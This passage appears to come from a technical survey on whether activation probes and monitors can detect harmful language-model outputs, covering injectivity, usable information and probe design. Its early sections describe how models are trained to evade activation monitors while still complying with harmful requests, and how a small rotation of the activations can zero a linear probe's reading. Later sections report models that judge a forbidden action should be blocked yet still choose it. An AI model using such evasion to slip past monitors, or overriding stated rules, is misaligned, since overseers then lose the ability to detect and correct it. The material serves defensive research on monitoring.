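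They propose that a model's representations are "highly malleable", meaning that the model can represent a concept or carry out a behaviour using a broad range of activations. The retraining result is the better evidence for this. A single failure could mean that the monitor had one blind spot, which more training data would fix, but 70 rounds of retraining should have been enough to find the blind spots if there were only a few. However, the result covers only particular monitors and doesn't show whether a monitor of a different design would also have failed.

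The same probes did well against ordinary jailbreaks, which were not designed to evade a monitor. The better probes usually caught at least 90% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%, despite not being trained on jailbreaks. Successful harmful answers thus tend to come with recognisable activations when nobody is trying to hide them. This fits the simple-probe claim for those outputs, so a probe can be worth running even if the fixed-detector claim is false. But the fixed-detector claim also covers people who are trying to evade the detector, so it fails, at least for the probes tested.

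Representations can also shift when nobody is trying to evade a detector. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained linear probes on Google's Gemma 3 models to tell true answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones. They asked the questions with no conversation beforehand, added "Yes" or "No", and read the activations at that word. When they repeated the test after telling the model that it was "opposite day" and showing it a few reversed answers, the false answers scored as more factual than the true ones. The scores from a probe for ethical answers also reversed.

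The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe that included opposite-day examples with the correct labels. The new probe worked on opposite day, but its scores could still reverse in longer conversations. In one conversation, where an AI system discusses whether it is conscious, the scores reversed for questions about subjective experience, such as "Do you experience qualia?", but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. Replaying a conversation that another model had written was enough to cause the change. A science-fiction story on the topic, presented plainly as a story, had much less effect.

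These results concern factuality and ethics rather than harmful output, and the questions that flipped were mostly about the conversation itself. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be representing what is true for the role it is playing. If so, a probe could still be measuring something stable, but not the property it is labelled as measuring. Either way, a threshold that a defender set using short, ordinary exchanges may mean something different by the tenth turn of a role-play, even if nobody intended the change.

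### What evasion costs

Activations are malleable, but only within limits. When Bailey and colleagues applied monitors to a model writing SQL, the language for querying databases, evading the monitors made the model's queries less accurate. They could judge accuracy objectively by checking whether each query returned the right entries from a database. In a separate test, they looked for activations that were almost at right angles to the usual ones but kept the model's original behaviour, and failed to find any.

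A failed search is weak evidence that nothing is there, but this one fits the circuit-breaker results, in which a similar turn in the activations removed much of a model's ability to write harmful answers. Perhaps a behaviour can survive many changes to the activations but not a wholesale replacement of them. But a much smaller change can be enough to evade a linear probe. If a vector has length 100 and a component of 10 along the probe's direction, turning it by about 6° can bring the probe's reading to zero.

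The SQL result is more informative. Changing the activations those monitors read made the queries less accurate, which suggests that some of the information in them is needed to write correct queries, or is hard to separate from information that is. If so, an attacker who wants an answer that is both good and unflagged can't choose the activations freely. Bailey and colleagues (2026) call this an "obfuscation tax" in a later version of the paper, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations. They also find that some probe designs are more robust than others, and conclude that defenders can reduce the weakness but not remove it.

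It is uncertain how much evading a detector degrades harmful content, because the evidence comes from one task, writing SQL queries. A query with one wrong column name is useless, whereas an insulting message or a piece of propaganda can contain many mistakes and still be effective. Detailed technical instructions may be closer to SQL, since a small error can ruin them. If so, evasion would do the most damage to some of the answers that defenders worry about most. The 90% success rate on harmful requests doesn't show whether this is true, because it measures how often an automated grader judged that the model had complied usefully, not whether every step in an answer was right.

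Even if evading the monitors greatly reduced the model's performance, that wouldn't make the fixed-detector claim true. The model still wrote SQL that the monitors failed to flag, though with more errors. The loss of performance protects people only if harmful answers stop being useful before the monitor's score falls below its threshold. Whether that happens depends on the task, the probe, and how closely the property the probe detects is tied to producing the answer. A model can hardly write a valid SQL query without representing that it is writing SQL, but it may not need to represent whether an answer is harmful to write it.

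## The case that a model need not represent harm in order to produce it

A model may be able to write a harmful text without representing that it is harmful. Some people expect harmful outputs to depend on a distinctive mechanism, and others expect the model to represent harm in too many ways for a detector to cover. Both groups assume that the model computes something about harm, so both could be wrong.

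A language model learns to predict text, so working out whether a text is harmful helps it only when the harmfulness affects what comes next, such as a refusal, a warning or an angry reply. A set of instructions continues in much the same way whether or not someone will use it to hurt people. Orgad and colleagues found that generating harm and recognising it rely on largely different weights, so a model might also generate harm that it doesn't recognise.

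### Harm that the model has no way or no reason to compute

Suppose two people ask a chatbot where and when a local choir rehearses. One wants to join, and the other is looking for a former partner who moved away to escape him. The same answer is harmless in the first case and dangerous in the second.

The harm label c(y) depends only on the text of the answer, so it is the same in both cases. The label has to become c(y, u), where u is the circumstances in which someone uses the answer. If both people type the same prompt and the sampling randomness is identical, the activations h and the answer y are identical too. Any function f(h) then has the same value in both cases, so it must be wrong about one of them. Even the existence claim therefore fails, however complicated f may be. A detector flags the harmful and harmless uses of this answer equally often, which means an AUROC of 0.5. If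 one person in 1,000 asks with a bad purpose, 999 of every 1,000 flags are false alarms.

In other cases, the text contains enough to reveal the harm, but only to a reader who puts its parts together. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes an agent, a model that acts through software tools, whose user asks it to reconcile an invoice. The agent calls a payment tool with the right vendor and amount, but the user had authorised only a review. No single message reads as harmful. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in models that plan for robots, where an instruction that reads as harmless can be unsafe when a machine carries it out. "Put the towel on the heater" would be an example.

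A model may also lack the knowledge to recognise a danger. Suppose a user who has mentioned a cat asks what flowers to buy, and the model suggests lilies, which are poisonous to cats. If the model never learned this, its activations can represent the lilies and the cat without representing any danger. The existence claim still holds, because a vet could label the answer as harmful from the text alone. The vet could also train a probe to flag lilies recommended to cat owners, but the knowledge that lilies are poisonous to cats would come from the vet, not the model.

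### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Most tests of probes compare harmful and harmless requests from separate collections, which differ in topic and style as well as in harm. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) holds the topic constant. Schwarz first fitted probes to separate collections of this kind in five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each probe used the direction from the average harmless activations to the average harmful ones. Schwarz then applied the probes, unchanged, to 70 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair were on the same topic, but only one asked for something harmful.

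The probes' AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on the broad contrast but 0.701 to 0.860 on the pairs. Schwarz had set the thresholds to catch about 95% of the broad harmful requests. At those thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. They flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest, a public collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. An earlier version of the paper reported a lower AUROC, 0.590 to 0.690, for three models on a set of 163 pairs.

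The probes did detect some of the difference, since the harmful request scored higher than its harmless twin in 83% to 93% of the pairs. But scores also vary between topics. Suppose a harmless question about locks scores 4 and its harmful twin scores 5, while the corresponding questions about medicines score 8 and 9. The probe orders both pairs correctly, yet any threshold that catches the harmful question about locks also flags the harmless one about medicines. The AUROC in this example is 0.75, within the range Schwarz found.

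Some of the missing information is in the activations. Classifiers that Schwarz trained on the pairs themselves had an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. However, a classifier that only weighted the words in each request reached 0.955 after similar training, and adding activations to text-only classifiers brought no measurable gain in the three models Schwarz tested. The wording of the pairs therefore contains clues, so these results don't show whether the models represent the harm or just the words.

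Another result is harder to explain by clues in the pairs. Schwarz fitted a probe to about 3,000 other requests, in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, and corrected for the directions in which activations vary most. Its AUROC on the pairs was 0.945 to 0.974, although it used no labels from them. With thresholds set on the same outside data, this probe and a related one caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On three other sets of pairs, they flagged fewer harmless requests, 5% to 14%, but caught only 56% to 91% of the harmful ones. These error rates are too high for automatic refusal, but the results suggest that the activations reflect more than the topic.

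None of this applies to the two people asking about the choir. Schwarz labelled each request by the action it asked for, not by any hidden purpose the user had, so a reader could label every request from its text alone.

### Harm in a sequence of actions

Jiao and Anderson tested whether models represent harm that depends on how the parts of an exchange fit together. They distinguish harmful content, which is visible in a request or action, from unsafe tool use. Tool use is unsafe when an action doesn't fit the tool it calls, the permission behind it or the source of the instruction.

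To isolate unsafe tool use, Jiao and Anderson used 180 pairs of trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's messages and actions. The trajectories in each pair had the same messages and final action, and differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called. In one pair, the agent logs in to Twitter for a user. The safe version of the tool has inputs named "username" and "password" and describes each one. The unsafe version names them "u" and "p" without describing them, so nothing in it shows which input should receive the password. For harmful content, they used 258 pairs with the same scenario and tools, in which the agent's output was harmful in one trajectory and safe in the other.

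Jiao and Anderson first tried three guard models, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The guards' output scores ranked the unsafe trajectory higher in more than 70% of the harmful-content pairs, but no more often than chance in the tool-use pairs. They then averaged the difference between the unsafe and safe trajectories' last-token activations at each layer to get a direction v. They scored the trajectories in new pairs by v · h, where h here is the activations at the last token. This ranked the unsafe trajectory higher in up to 94% of the tool-use pairs in the guards and 98% in general-purpose models.

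They also made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. In Qwen3-4B, the readout then ranked the edited trajectory higher in only 54% of pairs, so it wasn't responding to poor descriptions in general.

The directions for unsafe tool use and harmful content were nearly at right angles, with a cosine close to zero through most layers of the two general-purpose models. Noisy estimates don't explain this, because directions from two halves of the same set of pairs had cosines as high as 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in the other. If a probe reads the harmful-content direction w, moving the activations x by any amount a along the tool-use direction v leaves its reading unchanged:

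w · (x + av) = w · x + a(w · v) = w · x, if w · v = 0

A probe that reads only harmful content can therefore miss unsafe tool use, even when the activations contain it.

Another of Jiao and Anderson's tests is weaker evidence than it seems. Within a single benchmark, they removed the direction that separates all unsafe trajectories from safe ones, then trained a probe for each risk. When tested on the other risk, these probes did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.30 to 0.37. But results below chance are to be expected if the removed direction is the overall average difference between unsafe and safe trajectories. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of trajectories with each risk, and d₁ and d₂ are their average differences from the safe ones, that direction is the direction of n₁d₁ + n₂d₂. After it is removed, what remains of n₁d₁ and n₂d₂ must add up to zero, so the two remainders point in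 opposite directions.

A linear probe can cover both risks if its training examples include both. Jiao and Anderson trained one on six benchmarks and measured its macro-F1, a score out of 100 that balances misses against false alarms. It averaged 80.7, compared with 62.3 for the best guard. When they left each benchmark out of training in turn, the probe's average fell to 62.6, and the best guard scored 61.1. On the benchmark that supplied the tool-use pairs, the probe's score fell from 77.5 to 41.7. The activations may contain the relevant information, but a defender needs examples of the particular risk to find it.

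The tool-use direction also may not represent danger. It may represent only that the tool in use has a vague description, which is judged unsafe only in the benchmark's labels. Those labels mark a hazard, and nobody reran the agents to check whether harm occurred. The activations also came from models reading a finished trajectory, not from the agent that produced it.

### What models encode but do not say

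In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three models workplace scenarios in which the model could carry out an action that the stated rules forbade. Each model judged whether to allow the action and, separately, chose what to do next. In some scenarios, a model judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it when choosing. Even so, a linear probe trained on activations from the judgments also worked on activations from the choices, with an AUROC of 0.756 to 0.875 at the best layer, depending on the model.

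This information had little influence on the choice. When Chen and colleagues changed the activations to push the model's judgment towards blocking, its preference between actions shifted only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as it did under a change of the same size aimed directly at that preference. A detector can still use such a trace, but because the action hardly depends on it, the trace is not guaranteed to be there. Further training might also remove it without making the model less able to act.

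Models may also encode a danger that they fail to report. If so, a wrong answer about whether something is dangerous doesn't prove that the model has no representation of the danger. Security flaws in code are a good test, because a single wrong function call can make otherwise ordinary code unsafe. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained a linear probe for each of five models on pairs of Python functions, one flawed and one repaired. The training pairs covered four types of flaw, and the main test used 147 real vulnerabilities of other types.

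The probes scored the flawed function above its repaired version in 61% to 67% of cases. When Wiryadi asked the same models for a written verdict, they gave both functions the same answer in 72% to 97% of cases. That comparison favours the probes, because a yes-or-no answer can't show small differences. A fairer comparison uses the probability that the model gives to "yes", which ranked 45% to 58% of the pairs correctly when the models reasoned step by step before answering. The probe did better in all five models, but the difference was statistically significant in only one.

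Two other studies find information about security in activations. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) reports that linear probes on the activations of three models could detect vulnerable code, although the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 40% to 51% of the time. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a direction in Llama-3.1-8B along which tokens from a secure function scored high and tokens from an insecure one scored low.

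Models therefore encode some flaws that they don't report. But Wiryadi's probes were wrong about roughly one pair in three, and in preliminary runs they did no better than chance on flaws found mainly in C and C++ code. The models were also reviewing existing code, and a model that writes a flaw may represent it less well than a model reviewing it does. It is also unclear whether the probes detect insecurity itself, because repairs often add a check to a function and a probe could learn to detect those checks instead.

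### When the distinction appears in training

A model starts training with random weights, so anything it represents about harm must come from training. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) tracks this in OLMo2-7B, whose developers released checkpoints, or saved versions, from many stages of training. The study used the same method to classify text from the activations of 14 checkpoints. It measured performance by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful texts flagged with the share of flags that are correct.

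The average F1 was 50 after a billion tokens of training, which is what random guessing would score on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. It rose to 72 after 42 billion tokens and 80 after 5 trillion. The version further trained to follow instructions scored 90. Almost three quarters of the rise from 50 to 80 came in the first 1% of the tokens. Much of the distinction between harmful and harmless text therefore develops while the model is only learning to predict text, before anyone trains it to refuse harmful requests.

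These scores don't show that the early checkpoints represented danger. Even a network with random weights gives different words different vectors, so a classifier can separate two collections of text by vocabulary before the model has learned anything. The low score at the first checkpoint suggests that vocabulary differences didn't help the classifier much on those tests, but later gains could still come from better representations of topic and tone.

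The study also tested the kinds of harm that moderation benchmarks contain. People often respond to abuse and threats with anger or warnings, so recognising abuse and threats helps a model predict the text that follows. Far fewer texts point out an unusual security flaw, and a model could become good at writing code without learning to recognise such flaws. The OLMo scores don't show whether or when a model learns to recognise this kind of harm.

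### Harm that leaves only a trace of content

If an output is harmful only because of facts the model has not processed, the activations carry a trace of the output's content but not of the harm. The question about the choir is one example. Another is a harmful task that someone splits between separate conversations, each harmless by itself. Unless the software carries information from one conversation to the next, the activations in each contain nothing about the others. An operator could compare the conversations or check who is asking, but a probe on a single conversation can find only the topic. Flagging the topic would also stop everyone who asks about it for a good reason.

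When a model hasn't learned to recognise a harm, its activations can also represent the content of an answer without representing that it is harmful, as with the lilies. A probe can detect this danger without flagging everyone who asks about flowers, because the activations may contain both facts that make the answer dangerous. But the defender has to know about the danger first and supply examples of it. A probe that has learned only a general direction for harmfulness won't flag the answer if the model never connected those facts with harm.

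An unsafe sequence of actions can leave more of a trace when the conversation includes both the action and the rule it breaks. Attention can combine information about the two, and the probes that Chen and colleagues trained suggest that models often represent whether an action breaks a stated rule. If the user never stated the limit, as when the person with the invoice assumes that a review excludes payment, the model has to infer it. If it doesn't, it may represent the vendor, the amount and the payment, but not that the payment is unauthorised.

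## How powerful the probe is allowed to be

A vet who reads the model's advice about lilies can see the danger even if the model never learned of it. A probe could do the same if it were powerful enough to reconstruct the advice from the activations and then judge it. The harms a probe can detect therefore depend on how much computation it is allowed, as well as on what the model represents. A probe with no limit on computation can detect every harm that shows in the text, which makes the claim that a detectable trace exists nearly trivial.

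### A probe that finishes the model's work

The existence claim holds because c(g(h)), the harm label of the finished answer, is a function of the activations h. A probe could compute this label by running a copy of all the layers above the one it reads, finishing the answer with the same random numbers as the model, and having a judge label the text.

This requires the activations at every position, the random numbers and a correct judge of text. A probe that reads only the prompt's positions needs the random numbers because the same prompt can lead to different answers. A probe that also reads the answer's positions hardly needs them, because the model reads each token it produces and the activations there reflect that token. The probe also repeats the judge's mistakes, so if the judge misses 10% of harmful texts, the probe does too. No judge of text can label the answer about the choir,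 because its harm depends on who is asking.

The same recipe gives a perfect probe for any property of the text, such as whether the answer contains an even number of the letter "e". It even works for a model with random weights, which writes gibberish. We therefore learn nothing about how a model represents harm from the existence of a perfect probe unless we limit how powerful the probe can be.

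A probe this powerful is effectively a text classifier that receives the text in an awkward form. A defender with enough compute to run one would do better to run a classifier on the text itself, which the software already has. A probe is worth adding if it uses less compute, can act before the text is complete, or catches something the classifier misses. The classifier also protects against harmful answers produced through unusual activations, because it checks the text the user will receive.

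The benefit of combining the probe with the classifier depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose the probe misses 20% of harmful answers, the classifier misses 10%, and the system flags any answer that either one flags. If the misses are independent, only 2% of harmful answers get past both. If the probe misses everything the classifier misses, 10% still get through, and the probe adds only false alarms.

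### Different prompts, different states

In principle, an unlimited probe needs only the vector at the prompt's last position. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely give different vectors there, so that one vector identifies the whole prompt. The probe could recover the prompt, run the entire model on it with the same random numbers, and judge the answer.

To state the theorem, let r(s; θ) be the final vector at the last position when a model with parameters θ reads the prompt s. The model starts from random parameters with a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and goes through a finite number T of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability 1,

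r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T) whenever s ≠ s′

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. Mathematicians call a map with this property injective.

The proof relies on the fact that most transformer components are real-analytic, which means that near any point they equal a power series. For two prompts, consider the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the parameters:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

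D is real-analytic too, and a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, x² − y is zero only along a curve, and a point chosen at random from a square has zero probability of landing on it. To show that D isn't zero everywhere, we need only one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, we can choose parameters that switch off everything except that token's embedding and position. If they first differ earlier, we can choose parameters that make an attention head at the last position attend almost entirely to the position where they differ.

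There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the parameter settings at which any two of them collide still have no volume together. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient-descent step can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but can't reduce its volume to zero. Parameters that start at random therefore avoid the collisions at every step.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six models. They compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no pair closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest to another prompt's and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs in Gemma-3-1B, again without a collision.

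They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from one layer's activations. It goes through the positions in order and tries tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. It recovered every 20-token prompt they tested on GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the vector at every position, and they leave an efficient method for the last vector alone to future work.

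The theorem fails if a developer gives two tokens identical embeddings, because prompts that differ only in those tokens will collide. The proof also doesn't cover components that aren't real-analytic, such as rounding or a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the result to every layer and notes that it doesn't cover clipping or low-precision training either. In tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, rounding the activations to 8 bits caused no collisions. Rounding them to 4 bits, which leaves 16 possible values for each number, caused a few, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded the weights to 4 bits, but that changes the model without rounding its activations.

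Computers round numbers, so a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once prompts exceed about 3,900 tokens, so some long prompts must share a final vector. The prompts people actually write may still all have different final vectors.

The theorem is compatible with the slack in later layers, because different states can lead to the same output. For example, "What is 2 + 2?" and "What is two plus two?" give different vectors, but both can lead to the answer "4".

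Injectivity means that different prompts produce different activations, but it doesn't make the boundary between harmful and harmless activations any simpler. A fixed detector has to get that boundary right for prompts that nobody has written yet, and injectivity doesn't help it do so.

### Information that a probe can use

If the activations identify the prompt, they contain all the information in it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew out the consequences of this before Nikolaou and colleagues had a proof. They assumed that every word in every sentence gets its own vector, and measured information in Claude Shannon's sense, as a reduction in uncertainty. If X is what the probe reads and C is the harm label, this is

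I(X; C) = H(C) − H(C | X)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the label before reading X, and H(C | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the texts are harmful, H(C) is 1 bit.

By the data processing inequality, no computation on X can increase this quantity. A model's activations are computed from its input text, so they can't contain more Shannon information about the text's harmfulness than the text does. If the computation is reversible, they contain the same amount, so every layer scores the same as the text, whether or not the model has been trained. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers who want to estimate this information should use the most accurate probe they can, however complex it is. They also questioned whether probing makes sense as a scientific enterprise.

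Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that depends on what the reader can compute. An encrypted message contains as much Shannon information about an enemy's plans as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For a reader who can't decrypt it, almost none of that information is usable. If V is the family of probes the reader may choose from, the usable information, or V-information, is

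I_V(X → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | X)

where

H_V(C | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(C | X)]

f(C | X) is the probability that a probe f gives to the correct label, E is the average over cases, and inf is the lowest value that probes in V can reach or approach. H_V(C) is the same quantity for probes that ignore X. For example, a probe in V that always gives 90% to the correct label has an average loss of −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. If half the cases are harmful, the lowest average loss without X is 1 bit, so X contains at least 0.85 bits that probes in V can use.

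When V includes every possible function, usable information equals Shannon information. With a smaller family, computation can increase usable information. Suppose one layer holds two independent numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the output is harmful whenever they are equal. The layer holds 1 bit of Shannon information about harm, but a linear probe can do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, so the usable information is 0. If the next layer computes the product ab, which is 1 for harmful outputs and −1 for harmless ones, a linear probe on that layer can separate them perfectly. The usable information rises to 1 bit, while the Shannon information stays the same. A polynomial probe, which can multiply activations together, could have used the full bit in the earlier layer.

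In these terms, the existence claim allows every function, and the simple-probe claim restricts V to a limited family such as linear probes. High usable information in every batch doesn't establish the fixed-detector claim, because the definition picks the best probe for each mix of cases separately. In the earlier toy model, harmful outputs are at 3 in one batch and −3 in the other. If half of each batch is harmful, linear probes can use the full bit in either batch but none of it in an equal mixture of the two, because any weight that raises the harm score at 3 lowers it at −3.

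Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend the measure to what activations add to a baseline B:

I_V(X → C | B) = H_V(C | B) − H_V(C | B, X)

To estimate what activations add to a baseline, conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activations together, then compares their losses. In the language model RoBERTa, ordinary probing suggested that information about words' parts of speech fades in later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself fades. Ordinary probing can therefore understate what the activations add.

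If a defender has a text classifier, its score is the natural baseline for a probe. A probe might add something to the classifier even if it is less accurate, and a very accurate probe might add nothing measurable, as Schwarz found with text-only classifiers.

The same question arises for a much more powerful kind of probe, in which a second language model reads the first one's activations and answers questions about them in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared two such methods with a model that saw only the input text. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency. On Llama-3.1-8B, the better method and the text-only model both averaged 0.64 across six sets of questions. On Ministral-8B, the better method averaged 0.61 and the text-only model 0.68.

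Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from all the activations in a layer, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This worked about as well as the better method on most sets. When the second model had learned facts that the first had not, its answers tended to present those facts as if they came from the activations. A powerful probe of this kind might also detect a harmful request by reconstructing its text and classifying that text. The classification could be correct without showing that the first model represents harm, and it might add little to an ordinary text classifier.

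### Fitting any labels at all

Even a linear probe can be powerful enough to mislead when there are few examples. Take 200 activation vectors x₁ to x₂₀₀, each with 4,096 numbers. To give every vector a chosen score tᵢ, a linear probe needs weights w and a constant b that satisfy

w · xᵢ + b = tᵢ for i = 1, …, 200

Requiring a linear probe to give each of 200 activation vectors a chosen score produces 200 equations in 4,097 unknowns (4,096 weights and a bias). If the vectors are in general position, which here means that none is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), these equations have a solution for any choice of scores. The probe can therefore perfectly separate harmful from harmless outputs by scoring them 1 and −1, but it can also perfectly fit labels assigned by coin toss. All 2²⁰⁰ ways to label the vectors, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, are linearly separable, and the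 same is true of every labeling of up to 4,097 vectors in general position.

A perfect fit to 200 examples is therefore no evidence that the activations encode harm. The evidence has to come from the probe's accuracy on examples it wasn't fitted to, which would be about 50% if the labels were coin tosses. The same problem affects the simple-probe claim that a probe exists for every batch. For small batches, this is true whatever the labels are. The claim is informative about harm only if it concerns large batches, or requires that a probe fitted to part of a batch also works on the rest.

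*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) gives a bound that helps show how many labels are too many for a probe to memorise. If labels are independent coin tosses, N of them contain N bits, and a probe can't store more bits than its parameters hold. A linear probe with 4,097 parameters of 16 bits each holds at most 65,552 bits, so it can't memorise a million random labels. A close fit to a million real labels would therefore be evidence that the activations carry information about them, even without held-out examples.

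Good performance on held-out examples can still come from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and keeping that label wherever the word appeared. The activations can't encode these labels, so a probe that gets them right on new sentences must have recognised the word and memorised its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

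| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger network learned the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. The linear probe also memorised a good deal. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy than its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

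*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to another shortcut. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising their position. To check this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

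A control for harmfulness could work the same way. A researcher would shuffle the harm labels among requests on the same topic and train a second probe on the shuffled labels. If the second probe scored as well as the original, the original might be detecting only the topic.

Pimentel and colleagues dispute that memorisation by the probe is a problem. They argue that, in terms of Shannon information, a probe that learns a task is no different from activations that encode it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) takes a third approach, counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A complex probe then reduces the total only if it saves more bits on the labels than its description uses.

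### The non-linear representation dilemma

One way to check whether a model uses what a probe finds is to change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this test can also become meaningless if the method is powerful enough.

One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this checks whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test whether a model implements this algorithm, a researcher runs the model on this sentence and on another in which the giver is named first. A reversible function, the alignment map, transforms the activations so that certain coordinates should hold whether the giver was named first or second.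 The researcher copies those coordinates from the second sentence into the first, reverses the map and lets the model continue. If the model implements the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the model's output matches the algorithm's.

With a neural network as the alignment map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% on language models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so they can't be using the algorithm to do it. Their activations still identify the sentence, as in the injectivity theorem, so a powerful map can compute the required answer from them and find activations that produce it. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists for any algorithm and any network under certain assumptions, including that the network is injective, that every output can be produced from some state at each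 layer, and that the network solves the task. Their experiments succeeded even when the network didn't solve the task.

Linear maps gave more believable results. In a model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did. But a linear map can miss information that the model encodes non-linearly, and a map that isn't restricted to being linear can find almost any algorithm in almost any model. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to decide how complex the map should be.

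Even linear maps can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a model in which one direction separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and an unrelated direction makes the next verb singular or plural. A map that combines the two can make it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to set the verb's number, although it never does. They found such false features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Similarly, a method could combine a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones with another that triggers refusal, and wrongly suggest that the model uses the first to determine whether to refuse.

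The dilemma matters less for detection than for explanation. To show that a model represents harm, a researcher has to rule out that the probe computed the distinction itself. A defender can accept a probe that did so, as long as it still works on outputs unlike those it was trained on. The powerful alignment maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but failed on sentences with names absent from training. A probe for harm could fail in the same way on an unfamiliar topic, so its held-out examples need to include topics and kinds of harm that its training examples lack.

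## Whether harmfulness is encoded as a linear direction

Defenders who limit a probe's power usually limit it to computing a weighted sum of the activations. Such a probe can work only if harmful outputs change the activations in a way that a weighted sum can detect. People usually expect this because of the linear representation hypothesis.

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" covers several claims. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used it by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The strong version of the hypothesis is that every feature a network uses is a direction in activation space, and the weak version is that only some are. The strong version applies to harmfulness only if the model uses harmfulness as a feature, which it may not. The weak version could be true because features such as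 gender and sentiment are directions, even if harmfulness is not.

### Reading, steering and subspaces

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three claims about a concept such as gender. The first is that the concept occupies a subspace, so that the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" is parallel to the difference between "woman" and "man". The second is that a linear probe can read the concept. The third is that adding a steering vector to the activations can change the concept without changing others.

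At the last layer, the first claim leads to the other two. Let h be the final vector, and let γ(y) be the column of the output matrix for token y. The softmax function then gives

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = h · (γ("queen") − γ("king"))

Suppose the difference between the two columns is (2, 0) for "queen" and "king" and (3, 0) for "woman" and "man". If h is (0.5, 4), the logarithms are 1 and 1.5, so the odds are 73 to 27 for "queen" over "king" and 82 to 18 for "woman" over "man". The first number in h therefore measures gender for both pairs. Adding (1, 0) to h raises the odds of the female word in each pair, but has no effect on the odds in a pair that differs only in capitalisation, if that difference is (0, 1).

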